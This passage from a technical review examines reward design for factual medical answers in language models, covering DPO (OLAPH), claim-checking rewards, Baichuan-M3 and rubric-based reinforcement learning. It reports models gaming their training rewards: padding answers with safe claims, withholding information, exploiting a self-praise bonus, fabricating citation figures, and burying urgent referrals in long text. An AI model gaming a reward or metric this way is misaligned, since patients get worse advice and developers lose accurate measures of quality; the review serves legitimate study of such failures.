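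The measure of success is also the quantity that the weight controls. A model trained on a score should improve on that score, and the steady rise from 33.3 to 86.5 confirms that DPO works as intended. The rise doesn't show that the answers contain fewer falsehoods, because the classifier appears to count most omissions as contradictions.

### Weaknesses in the design

When K-QA Golden is the test set, the training data includes K-QA Silver. The two sets share no questions, but both come from the same 1,055 K Health users whose questions Manes and colleagues collected. The model therefore trains on questions from the same kind of patient, about the same kinds of complaint and in the same style. Good results on K-QA Golden show that the training carries over to new questions from K Health, which is easier than carrying over to questions from a new source.

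The gains on the other test sets give some idea of how much the overlap matters. Mistral gained 52 points on average on the two K-QA sets but only 16 on the other three, and Meditron had a smaller gap in the same direction. LLaMA2 and Self-BioRAG gained about as much on the K-QA sets as elsewhere, and BioMistral gained less. The overlap may have helped some models, but it can't explain the gains in general. Holding out both K-QA sets together would have shown how much the overlap mattered, with little extra work.

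A harder problem is that, with K-QA Golden held out, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for 84% of the 4,747 training questions and the statements for all of them. An answer scores well on ROUGE if it uses GPT-4's words, on BLEURT and BERTScore if it resembles GPT-4's answer in meaning, and on factuality if it makes the points GPT-4 listed as essential. The model never receives GPT-4's text, but every round trains it to prefer whichever of its own answers came closest to that text.

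Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating GPT-4. The test on K-QA Golden doesn't rule this out, even though doctors wrote its reference answers, because GPT-4's answers also score well there. After two rounds of DPO, BioMistral scored roughly what successful imitation of a GPT-4 model would produce, with 86.5 for factuality and 55.7 for word overlap, compared with GPT-4o's 85.9 and 51.7.

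Imitating GPT-4 would still have improved a small model in 2024, since GPT-4's medical answers were much better than BioMistral's. But the model would also learn GPT-4's mistakes and omissions. If GPT-4 left a warning out of its reference answer, no statement would mention it, and including it would not raise the model's score. Researchers could distinguish imitation from accuracy by training one model on doctors' references and another on GPT-4's for the same questions, then having doctors check both models' answers for errors.

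The paper also gives different results for what looks like the same setting. In the main results, BioMistral scores 51.1 for factuality on K-QA Golden after one step of OLAPH. In the experiment that varies the weights, it scores 81.2 after one step when every weight is 1 and the threshold is 200.

| BioMistral on K-QA Golden | Factuality | Word overlap (sum) | Semantic similarity (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
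| Main results, one step | 51.1 | 51.9 | 118.4 |
| Weight experiment, after fine-tuning | 38.2 | 24.2 | 111.1 |
| Weight experiment, step 1 | 81.2 | 36.9 | 113.0 |
| Weight experiment, step 2 | 86.5 | 55.7 | 112.5 |

The main results are 30 points lower on factuality than step 1 of the weight experiment, but 15 points higher on word overlap. The paper calls the first DPO round "step 1" in the tables for the weight experiment, but calls DPO "step 2" when discussing later rounds. This inconsistency doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because the main results don't match the fine-tuned model either. Self-BioRAG has a similar discrepancy, with 42.3 in the main results and 92.3 in the weight experiment. Jeong and colleagues do not explain these differences.

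Comparisons within one table are probably safer than comparisons between tables. The weight experiment is still good evidence that the factuality group matters, because its rows differ by more than 50 points and presumably come from the same procedure. BioMistral's absolute score after one round is much less certain. It could be about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's or nearly as high as GPT-4o's, depending on which table is right.

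### Later uses of the data and the method

Other researchers seem to have reused MedLFQA more than OLAPH's training method, and no independent group appears to have published a full replication. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) used MedLFQA's questions to test a way of removing doubtful claims from finished answers. Their program splits each answer into claims, estimates the model's confidence in each and deletes those below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using labelled examples, so that the remaining text has a known probability of containing no false claims.

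This method needs no training of the language model, but it can delete much of an answer. To give a 90% probability that no false claim remained, the program kept only 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% using an earlier way of estimating confidence. When the researchers aimed to keep at least 70% of each answer, the probability fell to between 50% and 85%, depending on the question. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, but lowering the guarantee to 63% kept nearly all of it.

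The probabilities depend on the accuracy of the labels. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the answers and then judge whether MedLFQA's reference answer supported each claim. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) both reuse these labels. The latter drew 2,000 answers containing 33,833 claims, or about 17 per answer. A reference answer of about a hundred words can't include every true claim that such an answer might contain, so some true claims are probably labeled "false". All three studies also treat any errors in GPT-4's reference answers as correct.

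Cherian and colleagues also found that some of MedLFQA's questions had nothing to do with health, and released a version without them. The counts in *Conformal Policy Control* add up to 4,851 questions, 97 fewer than in the original. Those 97 are only 2% of the total, so they are unlikely to have changed OLAPH's results much.

Parts of OLAPH's method also appear in later medical work. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares nine versions of DPO for models that answer questions about medical images. In one version, the model writes 20 answers at temperature 1.2, a program ranks them by ROUGE-L against the correct answer, and the top and bottom answers form a pair. This avoids close calls such as D over F in the Saxenda example. But OLAPH's weight experiment suggests that ranking by word overlap alone is risky, at least for long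 answers. The risk may be smaller for short answers about images, because they have fewer ways to use the right words and still be wrong.

*MedTrust-RAG* (2025) applies DPO to a system that searches medical documents before answering exam questions. As in OLAPH, an entailment model checks the system's statements, but it compares them with the documents they cite instead of with a prepared list. On MedQA, the rate of "faulty reasoning", meaning statements that don't follow from the cited documents, fell from 57.9% to 43.0%. DPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning on most of the error types the researchers measured. These results support the general idea of learning from a model's good and bad outputs, but they are weaker support for OLAPH itself, because the questions have fixed answers and the system has documents to rely on.

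## Rewards for factual claims that do not favour padding or silence

In OLAPH, the model writes new answers once per round, and DPO then trains it on pairs of those answers. In online reinforcement learning, the current model instead writes several answers to each of a few questions at every training step. A program gives each answer a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Since 2025, several groups have used claim checking to calculate the reward. They found that a model can raise its share of supported claims without correcting any errors, and they changed the reward to discourage this.

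### Fresh answers at every step

Most of these groups used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. The advantage of answer *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. It also limits the size of each change and usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

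Suppose the evidence supports 90%, 80%, 80% and 70% of the claims in four answers. Training makes the first answer more likely because it is above the 80% average, and the last less likely because it is below. Once the model usually reaches 90%, an answer at that level is average and gets no further boost. In a fixed set of DPO pairs, the same answer would remain the preferred one throughout training, despite its false claims.

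Online training needs claim-checking results much faster than DPO does, though not necessarily more of them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,000 questions for both methods, with ten sampled answers per question to build the DPO pairs and four for online training. DPO therefore required checking about 40,000 answers and online training about 16,000. The DPO checks could all run before training began, but online training has to wait for scores at every step. Checking an answer with VeriScore took about two minutes. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by processing sentences, searches and claims in parallel, with a 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 high-end graphics processors.

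Other groups prepare reference material in advance. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, save up to ten web pages for each question before training. Their judge compares the whole answer with passages from those pages in a single pass, which lets it handle two to four times as many answers as VeriScore. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers prepare a checklist of facts for each question.

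The evidence that fresh answers work better than fixed pairs is mixed. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found only a small difference on six general-knowledge tests, where the share of Llama-3.1 8B's claims that had support rose from 45.0% to 67.8% with DPO and to 69.7% with online training on precision alone. Chen, Asai and colleagues found a much larger difference for Qwen3-8B, whose rate of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 40.6% with online training, both using VeriScore.

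### Two ways to raise the score without correcting an error

Suppose an answer about a missed dose of Saxenda makes ten claims, two of them false, so 80% are supported. Correcting one error would raise this to 90%. The model could get the same increase by padding the answer with ten safe claims, such as that Saxenda comes in a pen, because only two of the 20 claims would then be false. The patient would still read both false claims, in an answer twice as long.

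The model could also cut the answer to three claims it is unlikely to get wrong, which would raise the score to 100%. This would remove both errors, but also five of the eight true claims, perhaps including the advice about restarting at a low dose. In the extreme case, the model says nothing. That is sometimes right, since a model that doesn't know the answer should say so, but the score doesn't distinguish this from withholding something the model knows.

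Both problems appear in real training runs. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their averages also show padding. Adding a small reward for the number of supported claims raised that number from 30.0 to 38.3 per answer and precision from 69.7% to 74.5%. The number of unsupported claims also rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.5, so the higher precision came entirely from the extra supported claims. A judge preferred these answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time.

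In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a long answer only if every claim had support, with a small penalty for giving little information. The main problem was that the trained models said too little. One version of Qwen3-4B went from 16.6 claims per biography to 5.2, and its correct claims fell from about 4.8 to 2.7, so it was withholding true information as well as false. The share of biographies with no false claims rose from 5% to 44%, but this counts refusals as correct, and the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the questions.

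But shorter answers don't always lose facts. In another version, the model also wrote a summary of its reasoning for the judge to check. Its biographies averaged 8.0 claims, of which about 6.1 were correct, more than before training.

There is no simple way to prevent silence. When the researchers rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, its answers got longer but were less accurate than those from any other method they compared, on all three tests. A penalty for long answers, as in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, discourages padding but could encourage silence. Caution also seems easier to learn than accuracy. On trivia questions, another model's rate of false answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its rate of correct answers rose mainly afterwards.

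### Baichuan-M3

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) made the most detailed medical attempt to prevent both problems. They trained a 235-billion-parameter model for the Chinese company Baichuan. They had trained its predecessor mainly on rubrics like those in HealthBench. As that model's scores levelled off, it added rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which increased the risk of false claims. For the new model, they combined the rubric with a claim checker.

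The checker starts by extracting claims. GPT-5 did this well but was too slow for online training, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. The small model found 72.8% of the claims on GPT-5's lists, compared with 30.5% for a model of the same size without this training. More than a quarter of the claims GPT-5 would have extracted therefore went unchecked during training.

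A second model searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources for evidence on each claim. It can search several times and decides when it has enough evidence. It then labels the claim "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain".

One training step can produce thousands of claims, but a model's answers to the same question tend to repeat many of them. The researchers therefore store every verdict in a cache. If a new claim has the same wording as an old one, the program reuses the verdict. Otherwise it looks for an old claim with a similar meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from under 40% to about 80% during training, and the cache removed about 85% of the searches.

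"Take 400 mg three times a day" and "Take 800 mg three times a day" are worded so similarly that the higher dose could be marked "supported" just because the lower one is. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that the next stage, which groups and weights the claims, deals with it. I doubt that it does so fully, because the grouping also relies on similarity of meaning and could merge the same two doses again.

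#### The reward

The rubric provides a task score *T* between 0 and 1. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* between −10 and 10, and *aᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not:

*T* = (Σ *wᵢaᵢ* − sum of the negative weights) ÷ Σ |*wᵢ*|

The earlier rubric for a burn had weights of 10, 5, 5 and −10, and the answer earned 15 points. Its task score is (15 + 10) ÷ 30 = 0.83.

A simple reward would subtract a fixed multiple of the share of false claims from *T*. The researchers rejected this because it encourages both padding and silence. Instead, they first group claims with similar meanings and keep one from each group, so repeating a true fact in different words doesn't help. Each remaining claim *k* gets a weight *vₖ*, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The weighted share of unsupported claims is

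*U* = Σ *vₖbₖ* ÷ (Σ *vₖ* + ε)

where *bₖ* is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The researchers intend the weights to make errors in core diagnostic statements count for more than errors in marginal ones. But the formula compares a claim only with the answer, not with the question or the risk to the patient, so an irrelevant fact with a sentence to itself could get a high weight. The method also blocks repetitive padding much better than varied padding. Suppose an answer has two false claims with weight 0.9 and eight true ones with weight 0.6, so *U* is 0.27. Adding ten rewordings of one new fact, also with weight 0.6, lowers *U* only to 0.25, because the rewordings count as one claim. Adding ten different facts of the same weight lowers it to 0.14.

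The total reward is

*R* = *T* − *g*(*T*) × *U*, where *g*(*T*) = σ(10 × (*T* − 0.85) ÷ 0.2)

and σ is the same function as in DPO. The penalty is almost zero when *T* is below 0.75, half strength at 0.85 and almost full strength above 0.95. The burn answer, at 0.83, would face about 30% of the full penalty. This lets the model learn to give useful answers before false claims cost it much, so it has less reason to start by saying very little.

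The formula can give a better answer a lower total reward, a side effect that the researchers don't discuss. If *U* is 0.2, an answer with a task score of 0.80 gets a total reward of 0.785, but one with a task score of 0.90 gets only 0.715, because the penalty grows faster than the task score. This can happen whenever *U* is above 0.08, so the reward could teach a model that makes many unsupported claims to stay slightly less helpful.

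#### Results on HealthBench-Hallu

The researchers created HealthBench-Hallu to measure false claims in a model's answers to HealthBench questions.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 (predecessor) | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without factual training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

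Factual training cut refuted claims by 48% and uncertain ones by 43%, but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims than Baichuan-M3. Dou and colleagues report the lowest hallucination rate for Baichuan-M3, at 3.5% against 3.8% for GPT-5.2, because they count each uncertain claim as half an error.

The small drop on HealthBench is good evidence against widespread silence, since an answer that left out much of the needed content would lose points. It is weaker evidence against padding. Adding true claims would lower the error rates, because they are shares of all claims.

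The researchers also compared training methods from an earlier version of the model. With no factual penalty, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. A fixed penalty lowered it but severely reduced the HealthBench score. The full method reduced the hallucination rate to about 3.5% while keeping the HealthBench score near 66.5, compared with about 68 for training without a penalty. These results support combining grouping, weighting and a delayed penalty, but they don't show how much each part contributed.

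HealthBench-Hallu uses a stronger version of the checker from training. GPT-5 extracts the claims, and the program searches for fresh evidence instead of using the cache. This should catch errors caused by the small extractor or by stored verdicts. But the method of searching and judging is the same, so false claims that the checker tends to accept could go undetected in both training and testing.

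#### What the training changed

The researchers also probed the model's assessment of whether each claim was true and compared it with what the model had written. Among supported claims, the two agreed 88.3% of the time. Among refuted claims, agreement rose to 44.9% after factual training, so a larger share of the remaining errors were claims that the model also assessed as true.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the training mainly kept the model's answers within the knowledge it already had and didn't add new knowledge. This is plausible because the reward never supplies a correct fact. If they are right, more training of this kind would do little to correct false information the model has learned. There may still be room for improvement, though, because more than half of the remaining refuted claims at least partly conflicted with what the model treated as true.

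### Other reward designs

#### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues remove the benefit of padding by giving no partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An answer with two false claims gets 0 whether it makes 10 claims or 20, and each extra claim increases the risk of a 0.

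With this reward, Qwen3-8B's rate of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, slightly lower than the 40.6% from training on VeriScore. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training on VeriScore lowered it to 42.2. In biographies, the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, mostly because the model made about three quarters fewer false claims. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

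The reward alone doesn't prevent silence, because an empty answer doesn't contradict the documents. When the researchers set the penalty for drift too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. The reward also misses false claims about things the documents don't cover, such as the claim that a burn protects against tetanus. And an answer with one small slip gets the same 0 as an answer full of dangerous advice. If every answer in a group gets 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

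#### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add separate terms to discourage silence and irrelevant padding. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *C* is the number of all claims, the reward is

*S* ÷ (*C* + 1) + *a* × log(1 + *S*) + *b* × *W*

*W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not. The logarithm rewards detail, but each extra claim adds less than the one before. The weights *a* and *b* set the importance of detail and relevance.

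| Reward for Llama-3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*a* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*b* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
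| All three (*a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the relevance term. The researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model because it halved unsupported claims and its answers were preferred slightly more often than the original model's. Increasing the weight on detail brought padding back. But the relevance judge compares overall quality, so it may not detect that one vital warning is missing.

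#### Rubrics for what an answer should cover

Paying for specific information addresses that gap. In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the required and optional points for each question, and a third model merged the lists. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Optional points can add up to 0.2, but only once the answer has every required point. The reward is

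0.5 × *G* + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × *W*

where *G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and *W* is again a judge's preference over the original model's answer. An unsupported sentence costs the answer half of the maximum reward, but it doesn't cancel the credit for coverage.

The table shows average results on four general-knowledge tests. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence.

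| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported | Qwen3-4B: coverage | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported | DeepSeek 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |

Rewarding only support made both models safer but less informative, and rewarding only coverage did the reverse. The combined reward improved both measures for both models. The DeepSeek results are better evidence than the Qwen results that rewarding only support reduces coverage. About 70% of Qwen's drop in coverage came from biographies written from memory, where its coverage fell sharply under every reward, including the one for coverage alone.

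The four versions of the Saxenda answer below show how the rewards differ. Suppose the question has five required points and no optional ones. The short answer covers two points and each of the others covers four. Suppose also that the judge prefers only the original and corrected answers to the comparison answer, and that the documents reveal both errors. The fourth column uses *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1.

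| Answer | Share supported | All or nothing | Precision, detail and relevance | Support, coverage and relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2 of 10 claims false | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Padded, 2 of 20 false | 0.90 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Cut to 3 true claims | 1.00 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Both errors corrected, 10 true claims | 1.00 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

The corrected answer ranks above the short one only in the last two columns. The precision, detail and relevance reward still ranks the padded answer above the original. The reward with coverage does not, and it ranks the short answer above the original, which is reasonable if the two false claims are dangerous.

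#### Justifications that match their sources

A model can also reach the right conclusion and invent the evidence for it. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) studies this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model that searches guidelines, drug information and research abstracts, then answers a medical exam question with citations. When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or didn't support them also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%.

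In one example, the model correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin for a man with diabetes who had had a heart attack. But its answer gave 38% as the reduction in major cardiovascular events in a trial of empagliflozin. The correct figure was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model had not retrieved the trial.

To discourage this, the researchers give credit for a correct answer only if every claim passes a check against its own citations. A small entailment model estimates the probability that the cited text supports each claim, and every claim must score above 0.7. The reward is

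correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × search use

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every claim passes, the gate is 1 and support is the average of the claims' scores. If any claim fails, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5. Search relevance is the share of searches that found relevant text, and search use is the number of searches divided by the maximum of eight. The last term discourages the model from collecting extra sources just to raise the chance that one will match. Without the search terms, a right answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1.45, while a right answer with one unsupported claim loses 0.25.

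This reduced the rate of missing or unsupportive citations to 4.7%, with accuracy at 75.1%. With the support term but without the gate, the rate was 12.8%. The model also covered more of the evidence that physicians considered important, so it hadn't improved by saying less. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-5.5 scored using the researchers' own criteria, the safety score was 64.5, compared with 51.3 for the answer-only reward.

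The evaluation is more independent than Baichuan-M3's because GPT-5.5 judged the citations, whereas a different, much smaller model had scored them in training. Physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of 300 claims. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the full reward but only 5.2 points for the one trained with the answer-only reward, which suggests that the answer-only model had mostly been answering from memory.

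The method would be harder to apply to patients' questions, such as "What happens if I miss a dose?", because they lack the fixed answers that let a program score exam questions. Developers would need a rubric or some other judge to decide when an answer earns the main credit.

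## Whether gains carry over to measures not used in training

Training a model on a score usually raises that score, whether or not the answers become more accurate. Researchers therefore also test the trained model on measures of quality that were not used in training. OLAPH and FactTune both did well on such tests. In two medical experiments from 2026, however, the training score rose while other measures of quality fell.

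### What an unseen metric can show

The argument for a trained model usually goes like this:

1. The trained model scores higher than the untrained one on an unseen metric.
2. That metric's errors are unrelated to the training score's errors.
3. So the trained model is more factual.

Researchers can check the first premise by running the test. The second is harder to check, and papers often leave it unstated. To see why it matters, think of each measure as having two parts:

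- training score = true quality + error of the training score
- unseen metric = true quality + error of the unseen metric

Training can raise a model's score on the training measure by improving its answers or by exploiting the measure's errors. If the unseen measure's errors are unrelated to those, exploiting the training measure shouldn't change the unseen score much, so a rise in the unseen score probably reflects better answers. But if both measures give long answers five extra points, a model that only learns to write longer answers will gain five points on each without becoming more accurate.

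The table ranks kinds of unseen metric from least to most independent.

| Unseen metric | Example | Errors it may share with the training score |
|---|---|---|
| Another formula on the same references | Testing with BERTScore after training on ROUGE | Mistakes and gaps in the references |
| Another source of evidence | Checking claims against textbooks after training on GPT-4's answers | The judge's habits, such as accepting anything on the right topic |
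| Another judge | Having another company's model grade the answers | Weaknesses common to language models, and gaps in a shared rubric |
| Human raters | Having doctors count false claims | Gaps in the evidence they use, and a liking for fluent text |
| Results for patients | Recording whether people take the right dose after reading an answer | Few, although many other things affect the result |

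The order is only a rough guide. One test can change several things at once, and people checking answers against a poor reference text may miss errors that a good model with a medical library would find. None of the experiments in this section measured patient outcomes.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy goes with rising true quality. It is hard to detect because true quality is usually unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known error to the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench conversations with the reward

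rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and 0 if not. The rubric score without the bonus was a proxy for true quality.

Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the total reward kept rising, but the model's score fell to 36.1, lower than before training. Bonuses for particular words and for phrases of blessing did less damage, with final scores of 44.4 and 43.2. The model tended to exploit a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already correlated with good answers, as length and extra detail probably do in medicine.

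A bonus this large is artificial, but in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found over-optimisation with an ordinary judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics, using a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. At regular intervals during training, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to score Qwen's answers to 300 test questions.

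The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising almost to the end of training, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, all three rejected 65%. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of the gain.

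A better judge helped a lot. With GPT-OSS-120B in training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score reached 31.9 and stayed close to that level. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. For example, both gave full credit for criteria that an answer met only in part. Two judges may therefore make related errors even when they are different language models, contrary to the second premise.

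Developers who can't afford a panel could use a signal from the model itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the gap was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked.

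### OLAPH's test with FActScore

Jeong and colleagues tested their models on K-QA Golden with FActScore, which normally checks claims against the Wikipedia page on a given topic. The K-QA questions come without topics, so the researchers chose topics from the entities each question mentions. They also built a biomedical collection of PubMed abstracts, full research papers, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks, in case Wikipedia lacked the necessary detail. They used GPT-3.5 to check whether the evidence supported each claim.

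The models' scores fell after supervised fine-tuning, then rose over the DPO rounds to well above their starting level. The main text shows this as a graph without exact values.

The second premise is fairly well supported here. FActScore uses different evidence and a different judge from OLAPH's training score, and it starts from the claims in the answer instead of a prepared list. It also doesn't use the classifier that seems to treat omissions as contradictions.

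But both measures could rise together for other reasons. An untrained model that rambles or repeats itself will do badly on many tests, so learning to answer the question could raise its scores on all of them. OLAPH also trains models to write answers like GPT-4's, and GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, may be more likely to accept claims worded that way.

The researchers also used FActScore without its penalty for short answers, and the main text doesn't report the number of claims per answer. A model could therefore have raised its score by making fewer claims, as in the earlier examples of silence. OLAPH's reward for covering must-have statements makes this less likely, but readers would need the claim counts to rule it out.

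The fall in the unseen metric after supervised fine-tuning deserves more attention than the paper gives it. BioMistral scored much higher on the researchers' own factuality measure after fine-tuning, so the two measures appear to have moved in opposite directions for part of the training. This may be because the fine-tuned models attempted full answers with many specific claims, while the untrained models often wrote little that a program could check. The later rise is more encouraging because the models had learned the basic task by then, although the first DPO round was still partly meant to stop nonsense and repetition.

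Jeong and colleagues conclude from automatic scores that a 7-billion-parameter model can write answers comparable to medical experts' in factuality. The study's three doctors compared GPT-4's answers with those of the K-QA doctors, and the main text reports no physician ratings of the trained models' answers.

### People check FactTune's answers

Tian and colleagues had people check their trained model's answers. They hired raters through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each rater received a question, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check it against, then counted the facts in the answer and how many were wrong. The table compares Llama-1 7B after fine-tuning alone with the same model after FactTune training on Wikipedia-based scores.

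| Answers | Accuracy according to | Fine-tuning only | FactTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Human raters | 66.2% | 83.8% |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | Human raters | 58.2% | 84.6% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% |

The raters found a medical gain of 17.6 points, about two thirds of the 27.2 points measured by FActScore. By the raters' count, the share of wrong facts fell by about half, from 33.8% to 16.2%.

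This is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned to exploit the small Llama model that checked claims during training. But the evidence still came from Wikipedia, so if an article was wrong or out of date, both the program and the raters could accept the same false claim. The raters were also crowdworkers rather than doctors, who might recognise dangerous advice on points the article doesn't cover.

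The size of the medical gain is doubtful too. Over the full medical test set, the share of correct claims rose from 63.0% to 70.7% between the same two versions of Llama-1, a gain of only 7.7 points. The rated answers may have been unusually favourable, or the researchers may have calculated the two sets of figures differently. The main text doesn't say how many answers were rated. If the sample was unusually favourable, the raters would probably have found a much smaller gain over the whole test set.

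The researchers also had GPT-4 count the factual errors in answers, and its average counts were highly correlated with FActScore's. GPT-4 was a different judge and apparently relied on its own knowledge, so this test is more independent in those respects. But a correlation between averages doesn't show that the two methods found the same errors or agreed about any single answer.

Together, the two checks make it unlikely that FactTune's gains were purely an artefact of its training score. But they measured only accuracy, and training also changed other qualities. GPT-4 judged FactTune's answers less conversational than the baseline's for 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 questions and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 samples.

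### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by online reinforcement learning on medical questions, each with a long, program-generated checklist. A judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the points earned as a share of the maximum, as in HealthBench.

They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage was the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness was the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which assess whether a response gets the decision right for the person asking. One criterion, for example, is whether the response clearly states that the person needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had not been the training judge, scored both.

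Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three training runs, all of which showed the same pattern. Appropriateness also fell by more than half for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

Coverage adds up points in the same way as the training reward, so it has the same weakness, even though the questions, criteria and judge were all new. Those differences would normally be enough for the rise in coverage to count as success on an unseen metric.

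#### How easy points make up for a missing decision

The weakness is that meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. Suppose a rubric for "My baby has a fever" has ten equally weighted criteria. One requires the answer to say that a very young baby with a fever needs urgent medical care. The other nine cover easy points such as fluids, light clothing and how to use a thermometer. An answer that gives the urgent advice and three of the easy points scores 40%, while one that omits the urgent advice but gives seven easy points scores 70%, so training favours the second answer.

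A model can usually mention fluids without clinical reasoning, but deciding who needs urgent care is harder. Each point earns the same reward, so the model can raise its score most quickly by covering the easy ones.

The researchers showed that this incentive existed before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and calculated how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the checklist without explaining it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording the answer (1.1). Recommending a needless, high-risk test had almost no effect, because no criterion forbade it.

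Training made answers about four times as long, increasing the average from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in a long text.

#### Testing other explanations

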